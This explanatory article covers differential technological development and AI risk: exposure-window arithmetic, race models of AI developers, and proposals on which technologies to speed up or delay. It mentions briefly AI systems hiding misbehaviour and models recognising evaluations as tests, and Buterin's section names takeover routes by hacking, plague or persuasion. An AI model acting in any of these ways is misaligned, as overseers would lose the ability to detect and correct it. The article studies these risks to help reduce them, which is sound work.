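# Differential progress between AI capabilities and the technologies that make AI safe

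## What does differential progress mean, and where did the idea come from?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) produces systems that can do more each year. It also produces methods for checking and limiting those systems and for protecting people from their misuse. The two kinds of work advance at different speeds, so people may face a new danger for some time before anyone has a countermeasure.

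AI agents are one example. Most agents are built on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to the text it receives. An agent connects this model to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next action until it finishes the task. Agents can now work on a programming task alone for hours. To check that work, the people responsible for it need a reliable record of what the agent did, a way to find out why, and tests of how it would behave in other situations.

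Synthetic video raises a similar problem. A video generator turns a written description into footage of an event that never happened, so newspapers and courts need a way to verify recordings, such as a signed record that the camera attaches to the file and editing software preserves. People can use a generator to make fake footage as soon as one company releases it, but signed records do little until camera makers, software firms and websites all support them.

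The length of the agent's unaided work and the realism of the generated footage are both AI capabilities, meaning things AI systems can do, whether or not they are safe or wanted. The checking tools and the signed record are safety-enabling technologies, which lower the risk from AI or its use. Differential progress is a change in how fast one technology advances relative to another. Writers on AI mostly use the idea, under several names, to ask whether safety-enabling technologies could arrive before the capabilities that make them necessary.

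### Relative speed and overall speed

A differential change alters the speed of one technology relative to another, rather than the speed of all research. Suppose that a dangerous capability is four years away and its countermeasure is six years away. The exposure window, meaning the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the working deployment of a countermeasure, is then two years. If all research ran twice as fast, the two would arrive after two and three years, and the window would shrink to one year. At half the speed, they would arrive after eight and twelve years, and the window would grow to four. The danger would still come first in both cases. Doubling the speed of the countermeasure alone would be a differential change, and the countermeasure would then arrive after three years, before the dangerous capability.

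Writers have not always used differential progress to mean the same thing. *Safety regulators* (Shovelain, 2020) lists several uses of the idea: comparing rates of progress, comparing the amounts of work that remain, checking only whether safe technology comes into use before unsafe technology, and looking at correlations, such as the overlap between the ability to do harm and the wish to do it. These measures can give different results. A countermeasure that advances twice as fast as the danger but has four times as far to go will take twice as long to arrive.

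Slowing down can also be differential, if it slows the spread of a technology but not the work on making it safe. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on how quickly a society should scale up a technology whose harms it does not yet know, is mainly about the value of learning before expanding, but its model can also include countermeasures. The technology starts in a bad state and turns good at a rate λ(l, t), where l is the scale of use and t is time. The rate falls, or at least does not rise, as the scale grows, because harms are harder to mitigate once a technology is in wide use. Limiting the scale lets people learn more about the technology and gives those who work on mitigation more time, though the extra time helps mitigation only if their work continues during the delay.

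Overall speed may even alter relative position without anyone intending it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) sets out a small model in which large organisations have access to a level of technology A and small organisations only to a lower level a. Protective capabilities draw on A, while the threat comes from small organisations. The ratio of the two is

safe capabilities / offensive capabilities = sA / [o(a + x(A − a))]

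Here s and o stand for how readily science produces safe and offensive capabilities, and x is the fraction of the newest capabilities that AI makes available to small organisations. If small organisations lag by T years and technology grows at an annual rate g, then A = a(1 + g)^T. Faster growth therefore widens large organisations' lead.

For example, with a lag of 20 years and x at zero, the ratio is 1.22 times s/o when technology grows at 1% a year and 1.49 times s/o at 2%. If AI gives small organisations half of the newest capabilities, the same acceleration raises the ratio only from 1.10 to 1.20 times s/o, and at x = 1 it has no effect. The result depends heavily on the assumption that attackers are small and lag behind. For the definition, the example shows that overall and relative speed are separate quantities that can still move together.

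### From nanotechnology to AI

The underlying idea is much older than AI. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg traces what may be its earliest instance to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era. They tried to dissuade rulers from attacking their neighbours, and they also tried to make aggressive war impractical by spreading knowledge of defensive warfare and helping cities under siege.

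The modern term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) thought it would be exceedingly difficult to enforce a watertight ban on a technology that has large commercial potential and needs neither rare materials nor large factories. For some technologies, such as destructive nanoscale robots that copy themselves, a single breach could be fatal. People have more influence over how fast technologies develop, and potentially over the order in which they develop. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", in which people try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

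His examples came from the worries of the time. In nanotechnology, he wanted defence systems in place before offensive capabilities reached many independent powers, since a technology that many parties share is extremely hard to contain. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons and the means of spreading them. He also named superintelligence, an artificial intellect far beyond the human one, among the technologies to develop early. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could shorten the period between the first dangerous nanomachines and an adequate defence against them. The founding text therefore treated advanced AI as partly protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now classify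 it that way.

The proposal rests on Bostrom's 2009 "technology completion conjecture", the premise that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research effectively ceases. Sandberg explains that even if everything obtainable arrives sooner or later, the order of arrival can still affect how much risk the world faces along the way. In one of his imagined histories, vaccines or antibiotics arrive before long-range sea voyages, which would have spared the New World its great epidemics.

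Bostrom restated the definition in 2019, in a paper on the possibility that some future invention could make civilisation very easy to destroy. In the later version, as Nielsen quotes it, Bostrom replaced "implementation" with "development" and singled out existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. He wanted the most delay for dangerous technologies that raise this risk and the most help for technologies that reduce it, whether the threat comes from nature or from other technologies.

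Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) extended the idea beyond machines. Their paper *Intelligence explosion* reviewed the case that human-level AI could lead to vastly superhuman AI, and recommended ways to make a controlled transition more likely relative to an uncontrolled one. They argued more broadly for "differential intellectual progress", in which people's judgement, philosophical skill and grasp of possible dangers improve more quickly than the power of their technology. By this definition, a better forecasting method counts as protective progress even if nobody builds a device.

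A policy version followed a decade later. Research on responsible innovation, which studies how to steer new technology towards socially acceptable ends, had mostly dealt with technologies one at a time. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposed looking at a whole portfolio and asking which technologies reduce the risks of others. Its definition, as co-author Sandberg gives it, is to "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". Bostrom had sorted technologies into dangerous and beneficial ones, whereas this definition depends on how one technology affects a specific risk from another, so a technology can be highly beneficial in general and still have no part in a given case. Applying the definition requires being able to anticipate or identify a technology's impacts and to intervene in its timing.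 The paper describes both as "sometimes viable".

Sandbrink and colleagues made more modest claims over time. The first version of *Differential technology development*, from October 2022, offered a "responsible innovation principle". In the December 2023 revision, they described the approach as "one lens" for generating policy options, which would then need wider scrutiny, and said that it could not replace broader governance of innovation. The revision also allowed for halting a risky technology, whereas the first abstract had mentioned only delay. They renamed the paper *Risk-sensitive innovation* when it appeared in *Science and Public Policy* in 2024.

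In machine learning, the idea has taken a narrower form called "differential safety progress", which means a gain in safety beyond what a general gain in capability alone would bring. The distinction is needed because more capable models often score better on safety tests even when no one has worked specifically on safety.

Since 2025, the term "differential AI development" has been used for choices about which applications of AI to speed up. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) accept that broad AI progress will drive many applications, both helpful and harmful, but think particular ones can be sped up somewhat. They favour tools that help people understand what is happening, tools that help rival groups reach agreements, and tools aimed at specific dangers, such as automated research on AI safety. They argue that a small speed-up could be crucial if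 it makes a risk-reducing capability arrive before a risk-generating one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related programme called "defensive acceleration" in 2023.

### Three kinds of risk-reducing technology

The most useful part of the policy work in practice is its classification of technologies by their effect on risk. In a summary of their paper, Sandbrink and colleagues call a technology risk-increasing if it does insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe, and they distinguish three ways another technology can reduce that risk. Climate policy is their model case, because governments and firms have deliberately advanced low-emission technologies ahead of polluting ones.

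| Kind | What it does | Example from energy and climate | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Modifies the risky technology | Carbon capture at a fossil-fuel power station | Alignment methods, which aim to give an AI system goals compatible with human welfare |
| Defensive technology | Lowers the risk and leaves the risky technology as it is | Barriers against flooding | Automated patching, which repairs software flaws before attackers with AI tools exploit them |
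| Substitute technology | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power | A system that proposes steps for a person to carry out, in place of an agent that acts alone |

Solar power also shows why early support for a substitute can have a lasting effect. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped. After ten doublings, the price would be about 11% of its starting value. Early buyers of expensive panels therefore helped lower the price for later buyers.

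Whether something modifies a technology depends on what counts as the technology. Sandberg classifies seat belts and airbags as defensive technologies on the ground that they leave the basic car unchanged, though one could argue that they do change it if the manufacturer has to redesign the cabin. The distinction is clearer for video generators. A hidden mark that a generator adds to everything it produces is a safety technology because it changes the generator, while a signature that a camera adds to genuine footage is defensive because it leaves the generator unchanged.

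The types of technology also differ in whose cooperation they need. Developers of a risky technology have to adopt safety technologies, and they may resist. In the 1960s, for example, the United States began to fit nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks intended to prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg reports that resentment in the armed forces delayed their introduction for years, and adds that safety features often do little good when they come late in a project. Defensive technologies do not need the developer's consent, but the people at risk have to install them. Substitutes depend on users who are willing to switch.

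Many technologies have no fixed place in the table because they are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both protection and harm. A program that finds software flaws, for example, can help engineers repair them and intruders exploit them. Disagreements over such cases lead Nielsen to doubt whether the category is well enough defined to be useful. Assessing a dual-use technology requires considering its offence-defence balance, the relative advantage it gives attackers and defenders. Bostrom treated developments that advance both sides equally as neutral for security, unless a country one regards as responsible makes them first. The balance can also depend on timing. Defenders who run a flaw-finding program on their own code for some months before anyone else has it can repair much of what it finds, but if attackers get it on the same day and repairs take weeks, it favours the attackers.

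## Why does the order in which technologies arrive affect risk?

The argument that order matters rests on three premises. People will probably invent both the dangerous technology and its countermeasure eventually, as Bostrom's completion conjecture implies. The dangerous technology can cause harm for as long as it exists without the countermeasure, and some harms are permanent.

Two worlds could both reach the year 2100 with the means to design new pathogens and with factories that can make a vaccine against any of them within weeks. One might have built the factories ten years before anyone could design pathogens, and the other ten years after. Their technology in 2100 would be identical, but people in the second world would have lived through a decade in which a designed pandemic could have killed much of humanity.

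The argument depends heavily on whether the harm is permanent. If criminals use cloned voices to empty bank accounts, and banks can refund the victims, a delay in developing countermeasures increases the financial losses but causes little lasting damage.

Harm may not follow when offensive capabilities advance faster than defensive ones. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the world could still be stable if using the offensive capabilities would be catastrophic. Some scholars argue that the spread of nuclear weapons has made peace more secure through deterrence, but others disagree. Deterrence also works only on attackers who have something to lose and whom the victim can identify, and it does not prevent accidents.

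### The exposure window in numbers

A small model shows how much the order can matter. Let the danger arrive H years from now and the countermeasure D years from now. The exposure window is then W = max(0, D − H), which is zero if the countermeasure comes first. Suppose that during the window there is a constant hazard r, the yearly rate at which a catastrophe strikes if it has not struck already, and that there is no hazard before or after. The probability of getting through the window unharmed is exp(−rW), so the probability of catastrophe is

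P = 1 − exp(−rW)

The figures below are invented. They use a hazard of 2% a year.

| Case | Danger arrives (H) | Countermeasure arrives (D) | Window (W) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 years | 9 years | 5 years | 9.5% |
| Countermeasure two years earlier | 4 years | 7 years | 3 years | 5.8% |
| Danger two years later | 6 years | 9 years | 3 years | 5.8% |
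| Everything at double speed | 2 years | 4.5 years | 2.5 years | 4.9% |
| Double speed, but 6 years of work on the countermeasure cannot be shortened | 2 years | 7.5 years | 5.5 years | 10.4% |

Making the countermeasure arrive two years earlier has the same effect as delaying the danger by two years, so the choice between them depends on cost and feasibility. If the countermeasure will already arrive before the danger, making it arrive even earlier adds no benefit.

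Doubling the speed of research halves the window between a danger and its countermeasure only if both arrive in half the time. Often the countermeasure can't, because it depends on steps that faster research doesn't shorten, such as following patients in a clinical trial for months, building a factory or passing a law. If the danger is four years away and the countermeasure nine, with six of those nine years taken up by such steps, doubling the speed of research brings the danger forward to year 2 but the countermeasure only to year 7.5. The window grows from 5 years to 5.5.

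The break-even point is five fixed years, the same length as the original window. If the original window is W years, f years are fixed and everything else runs k times as fast, the new window is W/k + f(1 − 1/k). This equals W exactly when f = W, whatever the value of k. Acceleration therefore narrows the window when the fixed time is shorter than the original window and widens it when the fixed time is longer. As research gets faster, the new window approaches f.

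Acceleration can cause a danger to arrive before its countermeasure when the countermeasure would otherwise have come first. Suppose the danger is five years away and the countermeasure is four years away, but three of those four years can't be shortened. At the current speed, the countermeasure arrives a year before the danger. At double speed, the danger arrives after 2.5 years and the countermeasure after 3.5, which leaves a year without protection.

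Uniform acceleration is thus safer only if it stays uniform through to deployment. Chan and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that faster AI research would speed everything up equally. Human and institutional responses may not speed up to match, and safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues also say acceleration could help if AI forecasting is easier to automate than help with building weapons of mass destruction, or if rapid progress pushes governments to act sooner, which would shorten some response times assumed to be fixed. Nielsen similarly doubts Bostrom's argument that early superintelligence could protect against nanotechnology, because superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

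The model leaves out several things that change the answer. One is that the hazard probably rises over time, since more people usually gain access to a technology. If the hazard rises steadily from zero to 4% a year over the five-year window, the total probability is still 9.5%, because the average hazard is still 2% a year. Bringing the countermeasure forward by two years cuts the probability to 3.5%, because it removes the two most dangerous years. Delaying the danger by two years has the same effect if the hazard starts to rise only when the danger arrives. But if the hazard rises on the same dates regardless of the delay, perhaps because the necessary computers get cheaper each year, the delay removes only the two least dangerous years and the probability falls only to 8.1%.

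Defences are also imperfect. If the countermeasure removes four fifths of the hazard, the remaining 0.4% a year adds almost as much risk over the next twenty years as the whole window did, and the total probability reaches 16.5%. Countermeasures also take time to spread. If the countermeasure spreads evenly over four years and the hazard falls in proportion, the total probability is 13.1%, the same as if the window had lasted two years longer. Better coverage can therefore reduce risk as much as an earlier start.

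### State risk and step risk

The formula covers only danger that builds up over time, not danger that comes with an event. Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) applies it to the timing of AI. State risk accrues each year that humanity remains in a vulnerable condition, such as exposure to asteroids or nuclear war. Humanity incurs step risk once, at a transition, such as the first time anyone switches on an AI system far more capable than people. The philosopher Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk", as the forum post *a simple model of agi deployment risk* notes.

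Delay affects the two kinds of risk differently. Each year spent in a dangerous state adds risk, whereas delaying a dangerous step does not make that step riskier and may make it safer if people use the time to prepare. But humanity is usually exposed to other dangers while it waits.

To quantify this trade-off, McAleese guesses that a superhuman AI created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Ord estimates that all natural existential risks together come to about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year. If those were the only other risks, a year's delay would reduce AI risk by 10,000 times as much as it added in natural risk. But human-made risks are much larger, and a long delay could leave humanity to face dangers such as engineered pandemics without a well-aligned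 superhuman AI that might help prevent them. On McAleese's figures, delay lowers total risk as long as each extra year adds less than about one percentage point of risk from other sources. He calls the estimates very uncertain, and the conclusion is only as reliable as his guess about how fast alignment research reduces risk.

Halting technological progress can also be dangerous, because existing risks accumulate. A constant 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe amounts to a 63% chance over a thousand years. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show that a "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up all technology alike, may raise annual risk in the short run and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Society spends less time at each level of technology and sooner becomes rich enough to accept greater sacrifices for safety. They find that acceleration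 typically raises total risk only if policy fails badly enough or the acceleration itself adds danger. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Goff (2025), summarising the argument, adds that acceleration may still shorten civilisation's life expectancy.

Step risk weakens the case for speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), explain that running dangerous experiments sooner doesn't change their cumulative risk unless the hazard grows more than proportionally with the rate of experimenting. Suppose a society will run ten experiments. If it runs one a year and each carries a hazard of 1%, the hazards add up to 10%, and running two a year for five years gives the same total. But if rushing makes people careless, so that the annual hazard rises with the square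 of the rate, two experiments a year carry a hazard of 4% a year, which adds up to 20% over five years.

The case for sector-neutral acceleration also depends on protective work speeding up along with everything else. In the example with six fixed years, protective work does not speed up, so acceleration raises the risk even though there is no step risk.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts both kinds of risk into one expression for the monthly hazard from the most advanced AI:

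hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed of advance) × exp(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows as long as safety research continues. Pausing capability research stops the step hazard at once. The state hazard of existing systems continues, but it shrinks as S grows. Each extra month of delay reduces all later hazard but adds a month of exposure at the current level. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a month of safety research removes about 8% of the later hazard and a year removes about 64%. Delay lowers total risk when the reduction in later hazard exceeds the state hazard of the added month.

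Slower AI development does not always reduce risk. If the state hazard is the same at every level of capability and there is no step hazard, slowing down only lengthens the exposure. This conclusion depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends once AI surpasses human experts in every field, perhaps because an AI that people still control at that point can help to align its successors. If the danger continued after that point, reaching it sooner would reduce risk less.

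The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. The condition is human mortality, a state risk that kills people every year while the world waits. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. For many of the parameter settings he considers, the best course is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause briefly before full deployment.

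Bostrom's plan puts the wait directly before the step. McAleese suggests that research may achieve more at that point because researchers can be more confident that the systems they experiment on resemble the one that matters. In the online text of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that an overall judgement would have to include important factors he leaves out. Anyone who gives weight to future generations would accept much less risk than he does to reach superintelligence sooner.

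### Do developers spend safety gains on speed?

The hazard, which this section has so far treated as a fixed number that protective technology reduces, in practice depends on how people behave. People may respond to protection by taking more risk because the activity seems safer, which is called risk compensation. Nielsen gives the example of the missile shield that President Reagan proposed for the United States. Many analysts thought that a country safe from retaliation would be more likely to strike first, so the shield could have made nuclear war more likely. The paper *a simple model of agi deployment risk* raises a similar worry that selfish people who value their own survival may accept worse gambles with AI than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce risk.

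Little data exists on how AI developers respond to safety improvements, and most of the evidence comes from game-theoretic models. In these models, the outcome depends on whether the safety technology makes precautions take fewer resources, makes carelessness less deadly, or speeds up the growth of safety knowledge.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a simple race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is the enmity between them, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

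Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), and the probability of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

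or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams face a 50% risk and five teams an 80% risk. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk altogether. Knowing more makes things worse: if the two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50% to 67%.

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no term for better safety technology, but adding one takes only a line of algebra. Suppose a new tool halves how much precautions slow a team down, so that the team scores c − s/2 instead of c − s. This has the same effect as doubling μ, and it reduces the risk in the race between two hostile teams from 50% to zero.

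Now suppose the tool makes carelessness less deadly, so that the probability of disaster is q(1 − s), with q falling from 1 as the technology improves. The teams then settle at a disaster probability of 1 − qμ/(en), which rises as q falls. In the race between two teams, it goes from 50% at q = 1 to 60% at q = 0.8. Cutting precautions now adds less risk, so each team cuts more. The risk peaks at 67% when q reaches two thirds and both teams have dropped every precaution. After that, they have nothing left to cut, so each further improvement lowers the risk, but in this model the risk falls below its original 50% only when q is less than one half.

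In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find a similar rise and fall in a richer model of two states racing to deploy a military technology. Each state's knowledge advances by chance through three levels, and at the highest level the technology is safe. Before then, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or deploy a less capable version it understands better. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which is less than 1, so each would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

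In one of the model's numerical examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is a level ahead, and the better-understood version carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the most capable version carries a risk above about 20%, both states can hold back from deploying while one is ahead. Below about 17%, the only equilibrium is for both to deploy their most capable version at every stage. Safety research that lowered the risk of that version from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall probability of disaster. Further reductions below 16% would lower the overall probability, because the states would already be taking as much risk as they could.

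A safety improvement is more likely to help when states are more hostile to each other, because hostile states already deploy their riskiest versions over a wider range of risk, which leaves less caution for the improvement to erode. Greater hostility still never lowers the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back partial safety results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. Their figures describe the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, so real rivals might do worse.

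Evolutionary models, in which developers copy whichever strategy earns more, produce a similar tipping point. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which safe developers pay for precautions and work more slowly, while unsafe developers risk a disaster that wipes out their own gains. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) shows that if unsafe developers work v times as fast, safe development spreads only when the probability of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/(3v). Below 1 − 1/v, unsafe development is better even for the developers as a group. Between the two values, unsafe development spreads even though developers would be better off if they all worked safely.

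For v = 1.5, the thresholds are 78% and 33%. A technology that lowered the probability of disaster from 80% to 70% would shift the population from safe to unsafe development. A technology that reduced the delay caused by precautions, so that v fell to 1.1, would lower the upper threshold to 70% and make safe development the winning strategy in more cases. In this model, a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. If it also harmed the public, unsafe development would spread against the common interest over a wider range.

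A subsidy meant to help safety can have the same problem. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines subsidies that make inputs such as computing power cheaper for AI developers. Whether they increase safety depends on whether safety or performance grows faster with computing power. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more so can do harm.

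The outlook is better when safety knowledge advances faster. Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance so that protective work can catch up. They model two firms that can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while a safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits, and the risk continues even during a pause until the threshold catches up. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

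In the simplest case, the hazard above the threshold is constant. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain restraint. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but permanent racing is not, because at least one firm would gain by abandoning the race. Between the two limits either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard of 0.3, the firms race when g is 0.5 (limits of 0.5 and 1), either outcome is possible when g is 0.8 (0.2 and 0.4), and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium when g is 0.9 (0.1 and 0.2). Faster safety progress encourages restraint here because a firm that stays at the threshold gives up less growth.

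However, firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as they can. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium. Each firm races because it expects the other to, although both might prefer to pace.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms see each other's progress only after a delay, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that information makes a race more dangerous, because the teams in their model choose their precautions once, and knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to take fewer. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond, so the prospect of starting a race deters a firm from abandoning restraint. Tools for monitoring rivals are therefore more likely to reduce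 risk where companies can change course after seeing what others do.

Even where rivals do not cancel out a safety gain, the gain may be small compared with the risk that racing creates. In Gan's calibration, three companies each put 5% of their computing power into safety research and pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Raising every company's safety share to 25% lowers the probability to 53.6%. If the companies instead keep their safety share at 5% but all follow the same rule on the speed of capability research, the period lengthens to 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1%. Most of the inputs are assumptions or come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrations. The large gap between 53.6% and 4.1% depends on his assumption that safety knowledge keeps growing at a steady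 rate throughout the added months.

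## Which technologies should come first, and which later?

Proposals for the order in which to develop AI-related technologies agree more about what to speed up than about what to delay. Several favour tools that help people foresee problems, reach agreements and withstand cyberattacks or pandemics. The proposals differ on whether any capability should be delayed, and on who could safely delay it.

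### What the main proposals would advance or delay

The most specific proposal for delay concerns the automation of AI research and development (R&D). In *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, the research organisation Forethought calls this the most worrying capability. Once AI systems can do all of the work, each generation can speed up research on the next, and progress could become extremely fast. An AI that people can easily control might soon be followed by a superintelligence that they can't. Governments would have little time to deal with the other new technologies that followed, and a developer could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage over its rivals.

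Most proposals for an international AI project would give it a monopoly on all training runs above a compute threshold. Forethought objects that this would block the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous ones. Forethought would limit the monopoly to runs above the threshold that are intended to automate machine-learning research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes. Governments would meanwhile encourage AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, deal-making and rapid teaching, ideally so that AI became superhuman at each before more dangerous systems arrived. Human thinking will not speed up along with AI, so decision-makers will need such tools to keep up with events. Countries outside the project would also have less reason to race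 if they could use many advanced systems without building their own.

The three kinds of tool that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt favour overlap with this list. Their "epistemic" applications include forecasting systems, fact-checkers and AI that helps people reason about moral questions, all of which could keep people from making disastrous decisions because they misread a fast-changing situation. Automated negotiation, a "coordination-enabling" application, might help companies or countries find terms on which they would stop racing. One "risk-targeted" application is automated alignment research. If AI systems could do this research, a problem that people had no hope of solving in time might be solved by using enough computing power. They emphasise acceleration partly because one group can often speed up a helpful tool on its own, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require a consensus.

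Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, aims to shift the offence-defence balance towards defence, on the political condition that this doesn't give central authorities more power (Buterin, *d/acc*, 2025). Buterin thinks free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy, because where attack is easy, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept permanent rule by whoever offers to protect them. He doesn't think central control solves this problem, since the central authority can itself be the source of the danger.

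Buterin divides defence into physical, biological, cyber and information defence. Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail. For biology, he favours filtered indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that local facilities can make from published instructions. People agree more easily on who the attacker is in cyber defence than in information defence. Nearly everyone regards a person who breaks into someone else's digital wallet as a thief, but people argue over what counts as misinformation. Buterin matches three of these defences to ways an AI might take over the world, by hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other.

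Buterin's original essay in 2023 offered no specific way to slow dangerous work. Critics in AI safety objected that the defences might take decades to build, while superintelligence might be only six years away. Buterin found this the strongest argument against the essay. If timelines are short, he would begin with legal liability for harm, and would consider extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, to give them a reason to secure it. If liability were not enough, he would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips might run only while they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. Each signature would cover every chip or none, which would make it hard to exempt a military. He regards both measures as stopgaps, since he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever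 a supercomputer can do about five years later.

In May 2026, more than 100 people from AI companies, universities, governments and civil society in 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. They want better ways to assess risks, build reliable systems and control those systems in use. They also made society's resilience a separate priority for the first time, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The priorities include tools that help defenders patch software faster, screening of commercial DNA orders, and tests that still work when a model recognises them as tests. The participants noted that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. So some of the technologies that should come first already exist, but developers lack a strong enough incentive to use them.

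| Proposal | Bring forward | Hold back | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, deal-making, teaching | Large training runs that aim to automate AI research or produce catastrophic technologies | Decision-makers must keep up with AI |
| Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt | Epistemic, coordination-enabling and risk-targeted applications | Not their focus | One group can speed up a tool without waiting for others |
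| Buterin | Defences that do not depend on central power | If timelines are short, the most powerful AI, through liability or a temporary cut in computing power | Easy defence supports both safety and freedom |
| Singapore meeting | Risk assessment, reliable design, control, resilience | Outside its technical scope | Prevention alone has not stopped incidents |

Forethought would hold back AI that can do machine-learning research, whereas Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would speed up AI that can do alignment research. These proposals conflict because much alignment research is machine-learning research with a different aim.

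### Why protective technologies are hard to identify

All these proposals assume that someone can tell a protective technology from a dangerous one. Nielsen has often found that thoughtful, well-informed people disagree, some calling a technology "obviously" defensive and others "obviously" offensive.

One of his cases is a second-strike force, the nuclear weapons with which a country could retaliate after an attack. It could devastate another country, but its purpose is to dissuade anyone from using nuclear weapons. Which description fits better depends on the country's military doctrine, its relations with its rivals and how easily it could use the weapons to strike first. President Reagan's missile shield is the reverse case, a defence that could encourage its owner to attack.

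Whether brain-computer interfaces, which connect the nervous system to a machine, should come early depends on who controls them. Buterin supports them because they could improve communication between people and keep humans closely involved in the workings of a superintelligence. Nielsen has heard similar hopes, but points out that a company or government could use an interface to influence or dominate its users. Early choices about ownership, security and open designs may therefore matter more than how soon the interfaces arrive.

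Nielsen considers vaccines clearly protective overall, even though an attacker could protect one side and deny the vaccine to the other. Geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, is more contested. Many people consider it a possible defence against climate change, but the climate scientist Alan Robock has identified risks such as a disrupted Indian monsoon, which could threaten the food supply of a large part of the world's population. Bostrom warned in 2019 against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals drastically alter the climate on their own.

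Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote includes both superintelligence and surveillance, the latter partly because it could make necessary rules easier to enforce. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. Buterin opposes central control, and one of his examples is a scenario in which everyone wears a tag that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. Nielsen also wonders whether people tend to call a technology protective when it addresses the danger they hear about most. In 2002, many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about superintelligence, so it may have seemed natural to use superintelligence against the dangers of nanotechnology.

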